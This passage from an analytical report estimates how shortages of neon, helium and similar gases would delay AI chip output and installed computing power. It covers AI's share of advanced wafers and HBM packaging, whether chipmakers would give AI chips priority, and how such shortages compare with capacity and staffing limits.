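| 10% | 6 months | 3.7% | 15 days | 6 days |
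| A third | 1 year | 20% | 89 days | 33 days |
| Half | 1 year | 30% | 142 days | 51 days |
| All | 3 months | 20% | 91 days | 34 days |

The assumed growth rate has little effect on the delay. At 3.3 times a year, the 10% loss causes a delay of 14 days instead of 15, and losing half of output for a year causes a delay of 131 days instead of 142. Faster growth makes the latest chips a larger share of the total, but it also makes up the shortfall sooner.

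A small loss of chip output, such as 3% for nine months, would set AI computing power back by less than a week and would be nearly impossible to find in company accounts. Setting it back by about three months would take a loss of at least a third, lasting about a year.

The last column assumes that output returns to its old path once the shortage ends. The number of lost chips then stays fixed, so it shrinks relative to the growing total. This understates the loss if the shortage also delays new capacity, for instance because plants lack helium for leak tests. If every later increase in output came three months late, installed computing power would end up three months behind and stay there.

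The formula also treats all chips as equally powerful. It would therefore underestimate the computing power lost if a shortage struck just as a new generation of chips went into production.

### Would AI chips be cut last?

AI chips make up a small part of the chip industry's production but a large part of its profits, so chipmakers would probably protect them in a shortage. How far they could do so differs greatly between production steps. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 12% of the world's advanced processor production (3 to 5 nm), but over 90% of the supply of HBM and of CoWoS, the packaging process that TSMC uses for most AI accelerators.

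Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from company revenue and typical prices, multiplied it by the silicon, memory and packaging in each chip, and compared the totals with estimates of world supply. Chip sizes, production yields and TSMC's packaging capacity are all partly guesswork, so the 12% figure could easily be off by a few percentage points. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 12% and over 90%.

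AI's share of the newest processes has risen since. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output at just under 60% in 2026 and expects it to reach 86% in 2027. These figures cover one group of processes at one company, so the rise from 12% is partly due to a narrower definition.

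Other products made at the same step can absorb a loss of output until none of them are being made, just as other users of a gas can absorb a shortage. If AI chips account for a share a of a step's output and a fraction q of the step's total output is lost, AI chips with complete priority lose a fraction 1 − (1 − q)/a of their output, or nothing if that value is negative.

| Step | AI's share | Largest loss other products can absorb | AI's loss if a fifth of output disappears |
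|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 12% | 88% | None |
| TSMC 3 nm, 2026 (The Decoder) | Just under 60% | About 40% | None |
| TSMC 3 nm, 2027 forecast (The Decoder) | 86% | 14% | 7% |
| HBM and CoWoS packaging, 2025 (Epoch AI) | Over 90% | Under 10% | At least 11% |

Priority therefore protected AI processors almost completely in 2025, but by 2027 it may protect them only against small losses. HBM is safer than the table suggests, because a memory maker that runs short of gas could make less ordinary DRAM and keep its HBM lines full. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that much of the growth in HBM came from capacity that memory makers had taken from ordinary DRAM.

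AI also needs only a modest share of the industry's gas. AI's 12% share of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in Epoch AI's figures is about 400,000 wafers. If interposers and HBM bring the total to 5 million wafers, and each takes three times the average amount of neon, AI would use about 12% of the neon in chipmaking, measured against the 2021 wafer total. If the whole industry were a third short of neon, AI's needs could still be met if makers of other chips cut their use by 38%.

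The incentive to put AI first is strong, but it varies between companies. A wafer that yields 50 processors goes into about $1.5 million worth of accelerators, at $30,000 each. Most of that goes to the designer and the memory makers. TSMC gets perhaps $25,000 for the wafer, plus the packaging fee, and might earn a similar amount from a wafer of phone processors made on the same line. TSMC would favour AI mainly because its AI customers can pay more. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI thought Nvidia could outbid Apple and Qualcomm for advanced wafers. Memory makers have a more direct incentive because the gross margin on HBM, which Bateman puts at 60 to 70%, is much higher than on standard DRAM.

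SemiAnalysis already describes smartphones as the "release valve" of the 3 nm shortage, because TSMC redirects wafers to AI as phone makers order fewer. This only partly supports the idea that AI comes first, because phone makers were giving up those wafers after rising memory prices had weakened demand for phones. In a sudden gas shortage, they might still want every wafer, and TSMC would have to break contracts or pay compensation to redirect them.

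Prioritizing AI chips also works poorly between companies. TSMC can move helium from phone chips to AI chips within its own plants, but it can't take helium from a small maker of car chips on another continent, whose supplier may be bound by a contract. If one of the three HBM producers ran out of a gas it needed, the other two could help only as far as they had spare machines, and all three had already allocated their 2026 output, according to Bateman.

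### Two severe cases

Combining the steps shows how severe a shortage must be before it reduces AI computing power. Suppose the world loses half of its neon supply for 18 months. All other users give up their neon, which leaves chip plants with a third less than they normally use. The plants also save 10% of their normal use, and they start with three months of stock.

The stock lasts 3/(0.333 − 0.1), or almost 13 months. For the remaining five months, chip output is 26% below normal. If production of AI accelerators falls by the same proportion, installed computing power ends up about five weeks behind. If they have priority, their production in principle need not fall at all.

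Each assumption could be wrong. Without any savings, the stock would last 9 months and output would then be a third lower for the other 9. If AI had no priority, it would fall about ten weeks behind. But the example ignores new supply, and 18 months is long enough for producers to add some.

A regional failure would be worse, because priority offers less protection when most of the exposed plants make AI chips. If too little gas reached Taiwan in 2027 and TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at half their normal output for a year, AI processors would be 42% short even with complete priority, because AI chips account for 86% of those lines. If all accelerators depended on these lines, installed computing power would be almost four months behind at the end of the year. An event of that size, such as a blockade, would probably also cut off fuel and stop ships from collecting the chips, so gas might not be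 the factor limiting production.

### Materials compared with other limits

These delays are short compared with the time needed to expand the chip industry. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading a plant takes about two years, partly because new lithography machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. It puts the time to build an advanced plant from scratch at four to five years. A shortage of plants limits output for that whole time, whereas a 10% gas loss for six months delays output by about two weeks.

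Studies of what could limit AI chip production have mostly looked at capacity and staff. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI identified packaging and HBM as the limits at the time. It projected that production of AI processors would grow by 30 to 100% a year, enough for 100 million H100-equivalents to be available for training by 2030. That figure was very uncertain, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. A disruption that removed 4% of installed chips would lower the central estimate to 96 million.

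The forecast has held up reasonably well on packaging. According to estimates that Epoch AI later used, TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, an increase of about 87%, which is near the top of the predicted range. The study was less successful on wafers. Its main forecast did not include AI chips coming to dominate TSMC's leading processes, although the study described this as plausible.

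By 2026 wafer supply had become the bottleneck for AI computing. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* finds too little advanced processor and memory capacity to meet demand, whereas packaging and power had been the main constraints in earlier periods. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." Wei has an interest in calling wafers scarce because TSMC sells them, but an executive at Broadcom, a TSMC customer, said much the same.

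This makes the supply of AI hardware more sensitive to material shortages than it was in 2025. When packaging limited production, processor plants could have lost some wafers without reducing the number of accelerators. SemiAnalysis expects effective use of TSMC's 3 nm capacity to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026, as TSMC moves some steps to other plants. With no spare capacity, TSMC can't make up lost wafers later by running its machines harder, so it has to take them from another customer or deliver less.

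In the long run, staffing may limit AI computing power more than any material does. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025), in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that human capital bottlenecks make it unlikely that manufacturing will provide a cumulative computing capacity of more than 10³⁶ operations by 2034. They still consider a large expansion from today's output plausible. A temporary gas shortage would have very little effect on that upper limit, and even a permanent loss of a fifth of the capacity would lower it only to 0.8 × 10³⁶ operations.

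The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also judges that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues. It relies on estimates that chip output could support training runs 100,000 times larger than that of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, while growth at current rates would require runs 10,000 times larger. That tenfold margin is much larger than any loss in the table of delays.

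The margin exists partly because a leading AI company can take a bigger share of the available chips. The report cites an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. If a shortage reduced the total by a tenth, a company with 20% could keep as many chips as before by raising its share to about 22%. The largest training runs might then go ahead on schedule, while the computing power available to smaller companies, universities and ordinary users of AI services fell by more than a tenth.
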